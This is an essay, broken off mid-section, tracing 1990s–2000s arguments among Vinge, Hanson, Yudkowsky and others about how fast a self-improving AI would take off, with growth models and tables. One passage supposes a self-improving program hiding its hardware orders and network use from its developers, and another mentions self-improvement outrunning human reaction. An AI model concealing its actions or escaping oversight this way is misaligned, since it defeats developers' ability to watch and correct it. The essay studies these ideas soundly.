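# Sudden self-improvement or human-paced change: how early Singularity writers argued about AI, and how sure they were

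## The writers, their forums and the terms of the dispute

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical arrival of intelligence greater than human, together with the change that people expect to follow. Scientists wrote about similar ideas in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1990s it became a favourite subject among transhumanists, who think people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. They disagreed about how fast the change would happen. Some expected that a machine able to improve its own design would far surpass human intelligence within days, or at most a few years. Others also expected very capable machines, but thought change would continue at roughly the same pace as it always had among people, firms and laboratories.

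Most of the argument took place by e-mail. The main forum in the 1990s was the Extropians list, run by a Californian transhumanist group. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky all wrote there. Yudkowsky went on to co-found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which, according to Goertzel (2015), later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its first aim was to build a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a program, possibly well below human level, built to improve its own design. He also ran a second list, SL4, for people who already took such prospects seriously. These groups were small and overlapping, and many of the same names recur for a decade.

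- 1965: The British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.
- 1983: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. His own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* gives it as his first attempt at the Singularity in print.
- 1991: The Extropians list opened.
- 1993: Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.
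- 1998: Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the next century. In September Hanson ran a discussion of Vinge's ideas on the Extropians list.
- 2000: Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute.
- 2001: The SL4 list was running by this year.
- 2006: Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias.
- 2007: Yudkowsky sorted Singularity writers into three schools. Vinge gave a talk on what would happen if there were no Singularity.
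- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on Overcoming Bias over whether a single AI could outrun the rest of the world.

### Good's argument

Good's reasoning takes up a few sentences of a long paper, most of which concerns memory, meaning and the brain. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than the people who designed it, and could produce a machine better than itself. The new machine could then do the same, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, his name for this repeated improvement, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

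He added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which later writers often leave out when quoting him. He also predicted that such a machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, but none did.

The steps up to the second machine are hard to fault once the definition is in place, but Good does not say how long the first machine would need to design the second, or how much better the second would be. A series in which each generation takes thirty years and gains one per cent would satisfy every premise without being an explosion. The later dispute is largely about how long each step would take and how much it would gain. The process, in which a system repeatedly uses its abilities to increase those same abilities, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. It is a case of positive feedback, in which the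 output of a process raises its later rate.

### Vinge's essay

Vinge quoted Good's passage with approval and made two changes. He widened the ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about, and he put dates on it. He listed four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that, with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
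- interfaces so intimate that the person using one counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depend largely on hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, so Vinge expected the event within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, the later date has not passed.

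Vinge gave his forecast a 25-year window, which seems narrow given the uncertainty he himself reported about how much computing a brain does. Experts at a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines could not agree on the amount. Most thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of a brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion.

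He relied on an analogy to predict how quickly change would follow. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would create a comparable gap. He thought the transition would probably be quicker than any earlier technical revolution, and he asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

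Vinge also considered a slower path. He gave several pages to what he called intelligence amplification, the gradual improvement of people through computers and networks. He thought it a much easier route than pure AI, and that its developers mostly didn't recognise what they were working on. He also described a case in which the Singularity never happens. Engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex systems, hardware levels off in the early 2000s, and progress ends in a comfortable golden age.

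Vinge also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind of human quality running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. This distinction matters for any estimate of speed. He doubted that faster thinking alone would produce strong superhumanity, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

### Hard and soft takeoff, exponential and hyperbolic growth

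Vinge's 1993 essay contrasts a fast arrival with a slow one but does not name them. By 1998 he was using names for both. In a message to the Extropians list, among the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he sorted the future into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff is a move from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in hours to months, though the forum LessWrong puts the lower bound at minutes. A soft takeoff is the same move spread over years, decades or longer. Vinge saw a high chance of a hard takeoff if the route was AI. He thought amplification might develop slowly and then turn explosive, and that a merger of humanity and its machines into one superorganism would probably be "very 'gentle'".

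Both definitions measure takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level, so someone who expects human-level AI only after a century of work can still expect a hard takeoff once it arrives. How fast the wider world changes is a separate question. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropian movement, treated the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence and the transformation of society as two separate assumptions, and doubted both. In his reply, Vinge stood by his expectation of a very fast transition, but he called a soft takeoff "ever so much safer" and hoped for one.

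Arguments about takeoff lean on two kinds of growth that are easy to confuse. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses both by means of a single equation for the growth of knowledge:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the amount of knowledge (or capability), X′ is the rate at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the formula X reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case, φ = 2, is hyperbolic growth. If φ is less than 1, returns diminish and the doubling time lengthens.

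In the example below, both quantities start at 1 and double in the first ten years. The exponential one follows 2^(t/10), and the hyperbolic one follows 20/(20 − t).

| Year (t) | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Time of the latest hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 years |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 5 years |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 2.5 years |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 1.25 years |
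| 20 | 4 | infinite | – |

For the first decade, an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell the two quantities apart, and at year 5 the hyperbolic one is slightly behind. By year 18 they are far apart. No real quantity becomes infinite, so Sandberg takes the infinity as a sign that the model no longer applies and that something outside it will take over.

The shape of the curve also does not determine the type of takeoff. An exponential process that doubles every week would be fast enough for a hard takeoff, while a hyperbolic process can appear slow for centuries if its final date is far off.

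### One word, several claims

Vinge chose the word "singularity" for a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description must replace it. He insisted that he did not mean anything would become infinite, and agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. By then other people had attached other meanings to the word.

In his 1998 commentary, Bostrom separated three claims: that technological progress will become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical (*verticality*), that minds greater than human will come into existence (*superintelligence*), and that people now cannot know what the world will be like afterwards (*unpredictability*). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear which of them defined the Singularity, and so whether the first two without the third would count as one. Bostrom granted that this was a question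 about words, but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and its existence would make further progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. These points amount to Superintelligence and a milder form of Unpredictability than his image of an opaque wall across the future. He called Verticality a plausible side effect, so his concept did not include speed, which most of his readers wanted to argue about.

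The novelist Damien Broderick brought a different division, Sandberg's, into the same discussion. In the *Transcension*, people change into something else by augmenting their brains or by uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer and running it there. The *Inflexion Point* is the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow. The *Wall*, or Prediction Horizon, is the date beyond which nobody can foresee events. Vinge recognised the Wall as part of what he had meant. The Inflexion Point is nearly the opposite of a runaway, yet according to *The Singularity*, on Sandberg's Transhuman Page, it was the meaning given in the Extropians' own FAQ. Two members of the Extropians' list could therefore agree that "the Singularity" was coming but expect contrary things.

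Nine years later Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools. *Accelerating Change* holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, it holds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves that allow forecasts. *Event Horizon* holds that prediction is limited once minds greater than human exist. *Intelligence Explosion* is Good's feedback loop. LessWrong attributes the three to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively, but Vinge fits more than one school because his essay also argues for the feedback loop. The schools also conflict. Forecasting from a smooth curve requires foresight that a strict Event Horizon view rules out, and a sudden intelligence explosion would depart from the curve.

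Sandberg later counted nine meanings of "Singularity" in the literature, and grouped the main ones much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had. He also noted that the term could mean a local event, involving one machine or a small group, or a global one, across the whole economy. "Fast" could likewise refer to the timescale of computation, hardware development, human life or history.

### The discussion of September 1998

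Conversations about the Singularity were common, but Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that they seldom stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. To focus the discussion, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Thirteen did so. Vinge answered each of them, and from 6 to 20 September Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join debated on the Extropians list.

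The thirteen were Gregory Benford, David Brin, Broderick, Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Hanson had also invited Good, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, but none of them wrote a commentary. So Hanson, who was also the editor, was left to make most of the economic case against a sudden runaway.

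The discussion did not stay focused. On 11 September a participant, John Clark, suggested that nanotechnology (here, proposed machines that build objects molecule by molecule) or quantum computers might bring about the Singularity even if AI did not. Hanson replied that many people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. As a result, he said, discussion broke up into a list of possibilities and no single view got enough criticism. He admitted that he had been answering Yudkowsky's own theory and ought to stop. He had not addressed Bostrom's scenario of nanotechnology and uploads because he believed Vinge had disowned it.

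Five days later Vinge wrote that he did not think he had written off Bostrom's scenario. He repeated his two points and added that they left the form of the world after superhuman intelligence entirely open. About half an hour later, Hanson conceded defeat. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but it now seemed to him to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans." In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but they were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

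That last charge is somewhat unfair, since Vinge had offered a reason for speed, the analogy with simulation, in 1993 and pointed to it again in his replies. But Hanson had a point, because an analogy without rates gives a critic little to test. The commentators' particular arguments are most of what survives from the exchange, and several are more precise than the concept they were meant to address. Yudkowsky later answered Vinge and five of the commentators in a long essay, *Singularity Analysis*.

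### Whether, how fast, and what follows

Much of the dispute came from mixing up three questions: whether machines or enhanced people will ever greatly exceed human intelligence, how quickly they would do so after reaching human level, and what the world would be like afterwards, including how much of that anyone can predict. Confidence about one gives little reason for confidence about the others. For example, More had "no doubt" that human-level AI would come but doubted the quick jump beyond it. Bostrom took a rapid transition seriously but thought people might be able to predict a good deal about the result from the new minds' goals. Vinge leaned towards a very hard takeoff but considered no Singularity at all the next most likely outcome.

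The questions also call for different evidence. Facts about brains and software help in judging whether superhuman AI will arrive, but not how fast change would come. The evidence on speed comes from growth records and the experience of research teams, which offer little guidance on what a superhuman mind would want. In his answer to Hanson, Vinge saw one practical link between the questions of speed and motives. He wrote that speculating about superhuman minds was fun, but that with a soft takeoff it became "a matter of life and death", presumably because people would then have time to act on their conclusions.

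## How a self-improving machine was supposed to run away

Vinge gave no rates with his analogy to simulation. Yudkowsky had offered some on the same mailing list two years before Hanson's discussion. In November 1996 he wrote that "everything goes to infinity" because a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, and he supported this with a short calculation about computer speed. He also included the calculation in a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, which he announced to the list on 18 November in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996).

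### The doubling calculation

Yudkowsky began with Moore's law, which people on the list used loosely to mean that computers double in speed about every two years. Human researchers had kept up that rate even though their own brains never got faster. He estimated that if the rate continued, computers would match the human brain around 2035.

From that point he let machines do the research. The first ones think at human speed, so they need two years to double the speed of computers. Their successors think twice as fast. They still need two years' worth of thinking for the next doubling, but they get through it in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on:

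2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. After n doublings the machines run 2ⁿ times faster than at the start, and 4/2ⁿ years remain. After ten doublings they are about 1,000 times faster than people, with a day and a half left, and after twenty they are a million times faster, with two minutes left.

Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two *subjective* years, meaning every two years' worth of machine thinking. The first objection drew a reply in the same thread that the scenario begins only when computers have roughly human intelligence, and that speed alone is enough from then on. The second objection is harder to answer, and Hanson returned to it in 1998.

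Another member, Eugene Leitl (1996), denied the premise. He thought computers had already entered a "saturation zone", with memory bandwidth hardly rising. He expected one more jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a halt at the limits of photolithography until nanotechnology arrived. Hardware kept improving for far longer than he expected, although much of the later gain did come from parallel processors.

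### Where the infinity comes from

A continuous version makes the assumptions easier to see. Let s be the speed of the researchers, with human speed as 1, and let

ds/dt = k·s^m

This is Sandberg's equation with speed in place of knowledge. The constant k sets the initial pace, and m, like his φ, sets the strength of the feedback. The time needed to go from s to 2s is the integral of ds/(k·s^m) over that range, which is proportional to s^(1−m). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. In Yudkowsky's series each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so m = 2.

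The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years whatever the value of m.

| m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 150 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 15 years | 30 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | just under 4 years | 4 years |

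The practical difference between an m just above 1 and an m of exactly 1 can be small. With m = 1.1, the thousandfold gain takes 15 years, compared with 20 for ordinary exponential growth. Even m = 2 gives a soft takeoff that becomes very fast only in the last few months, because the machines spend three of the four years getting from human speed to four times human speed. A hard takeoff in the usual sense would also require the first doubling to take much less than two years.

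Yudkowsky gets m = 2 because speed affects growth in two ways. A machine that is twice as fast does twice as much research in a calendar year. He also assumes that each year's worth of research raises speed by a constant percentage, so a faster machine gains more speed from the same amount of research. If a year's worth of research added only a fixed amount of speed, m would be 1 and growth would be exponential. If it added less and less, m would fall below 1. The infinity therefore depends on research staying about as productive as it was at the start, and whether each improvement makes the next one harder is a separate dispute.

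A feedback loop does not always produce a runaway. In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, for example, Ray Kurzweil assumes that the speed of computation is proportional to the world's knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the speed of computation. Together, these assumptions make knowledge grow at a rate proportional to itself (the case m = 1), which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil also reports that the doubling time of computer power had been shrinking, which these assumptions cannot produce.

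### Faster simulation

Vinge gave a different kind of reason for expecting speed, an analogy with simulation. He repeated it in 1998, in a passage that Finney and colleagues quote in their posts, and called it plausible that the speedup would look vertical compared with the human phase.

Faster simulation alone raises k but does not change m. If machines work through problems a thousand times faster than people, progress might go a thousand times faster, but it will not keep accelerating unless the faster simulations also lead to better simulators. Vinge took that further step in his 1993 essay, where he saw no reason why rapid progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter timescale. That is a weaker claim than giving a reason to expect it, and he put no number on either step.

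Hanson tried to make the idea testable by reading it as the claim that progress speeds up when the processors involved get faster. He saw two problems with this claim if economists' usual measures of progress apply. Progress accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the processor, the human brain, stayed at the same speed. Computers then became vastly faster during the twentieth century, but the rate of progress did not increase much.

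Hal Finney, another regular on the list, didn't think Vinge had such a simple relationship in mind. He suggested that simulation tools might make no visible difference until they passed some threshold of power, and then make a great deal. Computers could also run larger and more detailed models than a mind can hold, as IBM's chess machine Deep Blue did when it examined billions of positions. A threshold would explain why no effect had appeared by 1998, but it also makes the claim very hard to test until the tools reach it.

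Finney also proposed, more definitely, that at present rates computers would dominate the combined power of human brains and computers within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as human ones, the world's ability to solve problems might grow thousands, then millions, then billions of times. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument, but it gave him a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough to be Vinge's scenario. In the equation, Finney's proposal is again m = 1, because computer power continues on its existing course and problem-solving follows it.

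John Clark, who had proposed nanotechnology as a separate route to the Singularity, argued that human culture changes faster than human bodies because people can pass on what they have learned, whereas bodies change only through natural selection. In an AI this difference would disappear, because the machine could write what it learned into its own design. Hanson replied that this makes change faster, all else equal, but that nobody had shown how much faster or whether all else was equal.

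### Hanson's two readings

On 18 September 1998 Hanson quoted the doubling calculation to the list and called it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He took it to mean that the doubling time shortens as more computation goes into improving hardware. But he could not tell whose computation was supposed to count, so he tested two possibilities.

If the computation that drives hardware improvement is that of all humanity, brains and computers together, then hardware should have improved faster as the population grew. But Hanson pointed out that the human population grew greatly over a very long period in which computer hardware did not improve at all. The population had also tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computers. He also saw no reason why a model that counts human brains should leave out animal brains.

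Now suppose that only the computation of hardware researchers counts. Their numbers had grown over the previous half century, and Hanson believed that doubling times had not changed in proportion, although he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. He also argued that putting crowds of people to work on computers in 1700 would have done little to shorten the very long doubling times of that period, and that if the number of hardware researchers doubled next year, few people would expect the doubling time to halve.

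These cases are strong evidence against strict proportion, which the four-year series needs, but they do not rule out a weaker effect. Suppose the percentage growth rate of hardware is proportional to R^a, where R is research effort. Yudkowsky's series requires a = 1. If machine speed supplies the research effort, then m = 1 + a, so any positive a, however small, puts m above 1. Hanson's evidence is compatible with a = 0.1, for instance. As the table shows, growth would then run away in the mathematical sense but take fifteen years to produce a thousandfold gain.

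Hanson's cases also differ from the scenario because they involve adding researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's machines are individually faster. Two people may duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, while one person thinking at double speed does neither. A tenfold speedup could therefore advance research more than a tenfold increase in staff. But a faster thinker still has to wait for a factory or an experiment, so this difference doesn't show that progress would rise in strict proportion to thinking speed.

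Yudkowsky had also asked what would happen if the *quality* of thought improved along with its speed. Hanson replied that it was unclear how quality was supposed to scale, which left little to discuss.

### Chips that design chips

Damien Sullivan answered the same day with a different criticism. Yudkowsky had attributed the existing rate of improvement to "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan objected that engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate new chips before building them. Chip C0 helps design the faster C1, which helps design C2, and so on. He doubted that people could have built the chips of 1998 without the previous generation, at least not within two years.

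Sullivan also thought the essay's comparison of the world's total computing power with its total brainpower was misleading, because most human intelligence goes into seeing, talking, watching for the unexpected and "surviving office politics". He thought a better comparison would be between the brainpower an Intel engineer can devote to chip design and the power of the chips the engineer uses, but he didn't know how to estimate that.

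He concluded that machines would take over more of the work and that growth would stay exponential. He saw no reason for it to become explosive. This is a serious problem for the doubling calculation, because the two-year doubling that Yudkowsky used as his baseline already included feedback, so adding the benefit of faster computers counts some of it twice.

Sullivan's argument is less secure as a forecast, because people were still involved throughout the period he described. If people do a tenth of the design work and machines do the rest instantly, the job still takes a tenth of the original time, and faster machines cannot shorten it further. If machines take over the last tenth too, that limit disappears. Past growth with human engineers involved is therefore an uncertain guide to growth without them. Growth could stay exponential, or its pattern could change late and with little warning.

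### Yudkowsky withdraws the calculation

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson within hours that the passage was an illustration of explosive growth and positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He conceded that it was not plausible as an actual scenario. He saw no justification for continuing the doubling forever, or for assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities and the human doubling time. He added that the passage left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence as opposed to speed.

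He still thought the illustration useful as a minimum case. He argued that anyone who accepts that the world will be unrecognisable in a billion years accepts the change and is only assuming it will come at a comfortable pace. Sufficiently fast machines could fit a billion years of thinking into a short time. Once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. He wrote that people who study positive feedback in any field would agree that it vastly speeds things up and drives them to "unreasonable" extremes.

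That last claim is too strong, because a process with positive feedback could take four years or four thousand. A savings account at two per cent interest has positive feedback, and so does every case in the table with m above zero.

In the same message Yudkowsky made a much bolder forecast than the one he had withdrawn. Given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a "Manhattan Project", he thought he could produce an intelligence with superhuman scientific ability within five years. With much less computing power, it might take ten. The Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. His reason for believing this was that he personally thought he could do it. Nobody gave him a Manhattan Project, so the forecast was never tested as he stated it. But a programmer's confidence in a project he has not begun is poor evidence of how long it will take, and even weaker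 evidence of how soon a Singularity would follow.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky based his argument on software. A seed AI would work on its own program, and *Singularity Analysis* describes its progress with three quantities: *power*, the hardware it runs on; *efficiency*, how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power; and *intelligence* itself. Greater intelligence can raise efficiency, because a more intelligent program can do more to optimise its own code. Power is fixed in the short term, or at least capped, so at first the feedback is only between intelligence and efficiency.

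A simple series shows what the loop needs to keep going. Each improvement makes possible another that is r times as large. If r is 0.5, a first gain of one unit leads to gains of a half, a quarter and so on, and the total approaches two units. If r is 0.9, the total approaches ten. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction without using a series. If the gains shrink towards nothing, the AI has "bottlenecked". If each gain leads to another at least as large, or at least large enough to sustain the reaction, the AI has reached what he called the Transcend Point. His Singularity Point comes later, when the AI can also increase its power, for example by improving circuits or helping to develop nanotechnology.

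This is a better argument than the doubling calculation because it allows for failure and specifies what failure would look like. It still doesn't establish how long each round of improvement would take, which could be a second or a decade even with r above 1. Yudkowsky expected quick rounds because a program can edit its own code without waiting for new hardware.

He predicted that a seed AI would get stuck at an early stage, short of human level, and could only tune its existing parts until it understood its own architecture, the overall design by which those parts work together. It could then write new abilities or a better AI, and its intelligence would "snap" upwards, rapidly pass the human level and stop rising only when it was high enough to build new technology at great speed. He attached "no great force" to the claim that architecture would be the last obstacle, and called it a guess.

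He expected the snap partly because of what he called the AI Advantage, the combination of conscious thought with fast, exact computation. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue, able to wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second. An AI might also have a module that people lack, a "codic cortex" that perceives code as directly as the visual cortex perceives shapes. So an AI with all the human abilities would already be far better than people at programming, the skill that self-improvement requires.

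AI did not develop this way. The systems that write software in the 2020s learned largely from code written by people, and they work in human programming languages with human tools. Many are much faster than a person, but they have no separate sense for code. Their abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set by training, so even a system that fully understood its source code would know little about why it is good at anything. This removes one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden jump, but the general loop is still possible because a system can also help train a better successor.

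### The case for getting stuck at human level

More had doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to something far beyond it. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and strengthened it by arguing that all people have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a barrier for any mind. If there is such a barrier, the human level would be a sensible guess for where AIs will stop too.

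He answered that people do not design their own brains. Genes and the developmental processes they direct wire the brain, and these work at a much lower level than human thought. If brain design has reached a limit, it is the limit of that process, which tells us little about a mind that could redesign itself. He also thought that evolution had kept brains small because the benefit of extra neurons did not justify the energy they used. This answer weakens the inference from human uniformity, but it gives no positive reason to think that a mind of human quality would be good at redesigning minds.

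Yudkowsky was also uncertain about hardware. A crude seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a brain. Once it passed the Transcend Point and became as efficient as a brain, it would need only one per cent of its hardware to match its old intelligence, and could use the rest to improve quickly. But if human programmers were more efficient than evolution, an AI might reach human-level ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power, with no spare capacity and no way to improve on its makers' work. It could then stay at the human level through two or three further doublings of hardware. Although he is the writer most closely associated with a takeoff in hours, Yudkowsky thought this pause could last as long as ten years.

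### EURISKO

Yudkowsky had a precedent for the early bottleneck in EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It searched for useful ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and improved its own methods in a limited way by applying those heuristics to one another to discover new ones. Lenat used it to design a fleet for the space-war game Traveller and won a tournament with the fleet.

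It did not keep improving. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that its main acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains. It could refine its rules within a subject, but it could not build itself the machinery to work on a different one. This matches his distinction between tuning existing parts and understanding an architecture.

EURISKO is evidence that a program far below human level can start a loop of self-improvement, and that such a loop can stall. It doesn't show what happens beyond the bottleneck, because no program of its kind got that far. Some people in these circles nevertheless treated it as potentially dangerous. In a later forum discussion, *Let's reimplement Eurisko*, one participant was glad that Lenat had not published the source code and thought rebuilding the program would not help humanity.

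### From theory to a project

In a November 1999 message, Yudkowsky gave the self-improvement loop a stopping point, which the infinite series of 1996 had lacked. He wrote that a seed AI would keep rewriting its code and architecture until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology.

Work at the Singularity Institute then forced Yudkowsky to say what would come first. His long design document of 2001 was titled *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI). *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted to the SL4 list that August, named the first two milestones. The parts of the system had to work in isolation, and then they had to work together to produce a single thought. He called this thought "choreographed" because the programmers would have arranged in advance exactly how it would happen. A spontaneous thought would have to come later,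 and a program that could redesign its own mind later still.

In February 2002, in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky guessed how the effort would divide: 80 per cent on general intelligence, 10 per cent on making it self-improving, and 10 per cent on making it "Friendly", his term for safe and benevolent. The "seed" now included most of the problem of AI, which people would have to solve before a machine could improve itself. This is close to the order of events that More had assumed. Yudkowsky's expectation of what would follow had not changed. The abstract of his 2002 paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, lists recursive self-improvement as an area where AIs could have fundamental advantages over evolved minds.

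A long period of development below human level also gives the developers time to watch. A program that began ordering hardware, using the network in strange ways or making unusual demands on memory would probably attract notice before it was clever enough to hide what it was doing. This is an argument against a takeoff in minutes from an obscure beginning, but it is much weaker if the developers want the improvement and are helping to bring it about.

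### The loop in current AI research

Researchers now discuss the same loop in terms of automating their own jobs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers systems that could do all of AI development, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to building and testing new models. It examines the hypothesis that such systems would set off the kind of intelligence explosion Good described. Sceptics often reply that AI could not build better chips fast enough. An explosion in software would avoid that objection, much like Yudkowsky's first loop, in which intelligence and efficiency improved each other while the hardware stayed the same.

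The AI company OpenAI warned of this possibility in its early Preparedness Framework of 2023, saying that gains could come too fast for people to anticipate and react. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes that warning and reports an estimate, from interviews with AI researchers, that progress could speed up by a factor of between two and twenty. If AI capability doubled every two years at the old pace, a factor of two would cut that to one year and a factor of twenty to about five weeks. The lower figure fits a soft takeoff, while the upper one would bring a thousandfold gain in a year. Both are researchers' judgements about the future, and the range is so wide that it does little to settle the old dispute about speed. A single multiplier also changes only k, so it does not show whether progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump.

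In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60 per cent chance that AI research and development would be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He meant a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he is close to the work and has a stake in it, though he said he had reached this conclusion reluctantly. Such a system would remove the human engineers whose presence limits what Sullivan's example can prove. The pace would then depend on how long the machines took to train and test each successor, and on whether that time shrank with each generation.

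## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Hanson described an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter. Being smarter lets it do mental work faster, so each further 1 per cent takes a little less time than the last. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity within a finite time. Hanson doubted that the task would stay equally hard, because a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first and the remaining ones take more work.

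The outcome depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose the first 1 per cent gain in intelligence takes a week. If the task stays equally hard, each step takes 1/1.01 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many steps take a total of 101 weeks. If each step is 0.5 per cent harder than the last, the total rises to 202 weeks. If each step is 1 per cent harder, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, so every step takes a week and growth is exponential. If difficulty rises by more than 1 per cent per step, each step takes longer than the last and growth slows down.

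Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, came close to this point in December 1998. Brown wrote that an AI that raises its own IQ by 1 per cent doesn't learn from this how hard the next 1 per cent will be. It could be 10 per cent harder, 0.5 per cent harder or no harder at all, and the AI could find out only by trying. Hanson (1998) replied that this was what he had been saying. In the example above, two of Brown's three cases run away and the other stalls.

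The same reasoning applies to the runaway series that Yudkowsky had withdrawn. In a simple illustration, with figures from neither side of the debate, machines need two years to double their speed the first time, and each later doubling takes d times as much work as the one before. Since the machines also work twice as fast after each doubling, the doubling times are 2·(d/2)ⁿ years, with n starting at 0. They add up to 4/(2 − d) years if d is below 2.

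| d | Second doubling | Time to ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 1.9 years | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 20 years | never |
| 2.2 | 2.2 years | 32 years | never |
| 3 | 3 years | 227 years | never |

Yudkowsky's series had d = 1. Hanson gave good reasons to think d is above 1, but his argument works only if d is at least 2, and he didn't estimate it.

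### Schooling, factories, IQ and chips

Hanson gave four examples of improvement that did not explode, beginning with schooling. Students get smarter as they learn, and they also learn how to learn, which is a small feedback loop. But schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. This supports his point about easy gains, but schooling is a weaker model of self-improvement. Students keep much the same brains throughout, and each new student starts from the beginning, whereas an AI could pass everything it had learned to its successor.

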